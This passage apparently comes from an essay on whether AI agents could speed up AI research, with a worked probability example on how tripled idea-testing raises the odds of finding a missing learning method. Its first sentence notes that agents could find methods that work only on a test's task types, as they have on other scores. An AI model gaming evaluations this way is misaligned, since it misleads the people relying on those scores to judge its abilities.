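But agents could find methods that work only on the kinds of tasks in the test, as they have with other scores. A company would also need the varied real problems that Reed thinks such a test requires, and testing whether a system can learn over months would take months unless researchers found a reliable shortcut. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think it plausible that AI will speed up narrow algorithmic progress but remain less useful for major breakthroughs in learning.

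The agents wouldn't have to find the missing method alone, which weakens the objection that only a system with strong fluid intelligence could invent it. Suppose that people working without AI have a 10% chance each year of finding it. If AI lets them test three times as many equally promising ideas, the chance over one year rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Over three years, the chance is about 27% without AI and 61% with it.

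Those figures are based on the assumption that testing is what holds researchers back. Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to have more ideas than they can pursue, which supports the assumption for ordinary improvements. But if the missing method depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, faster testing helps much less, although it might produce unexpected results that suggest the idea.
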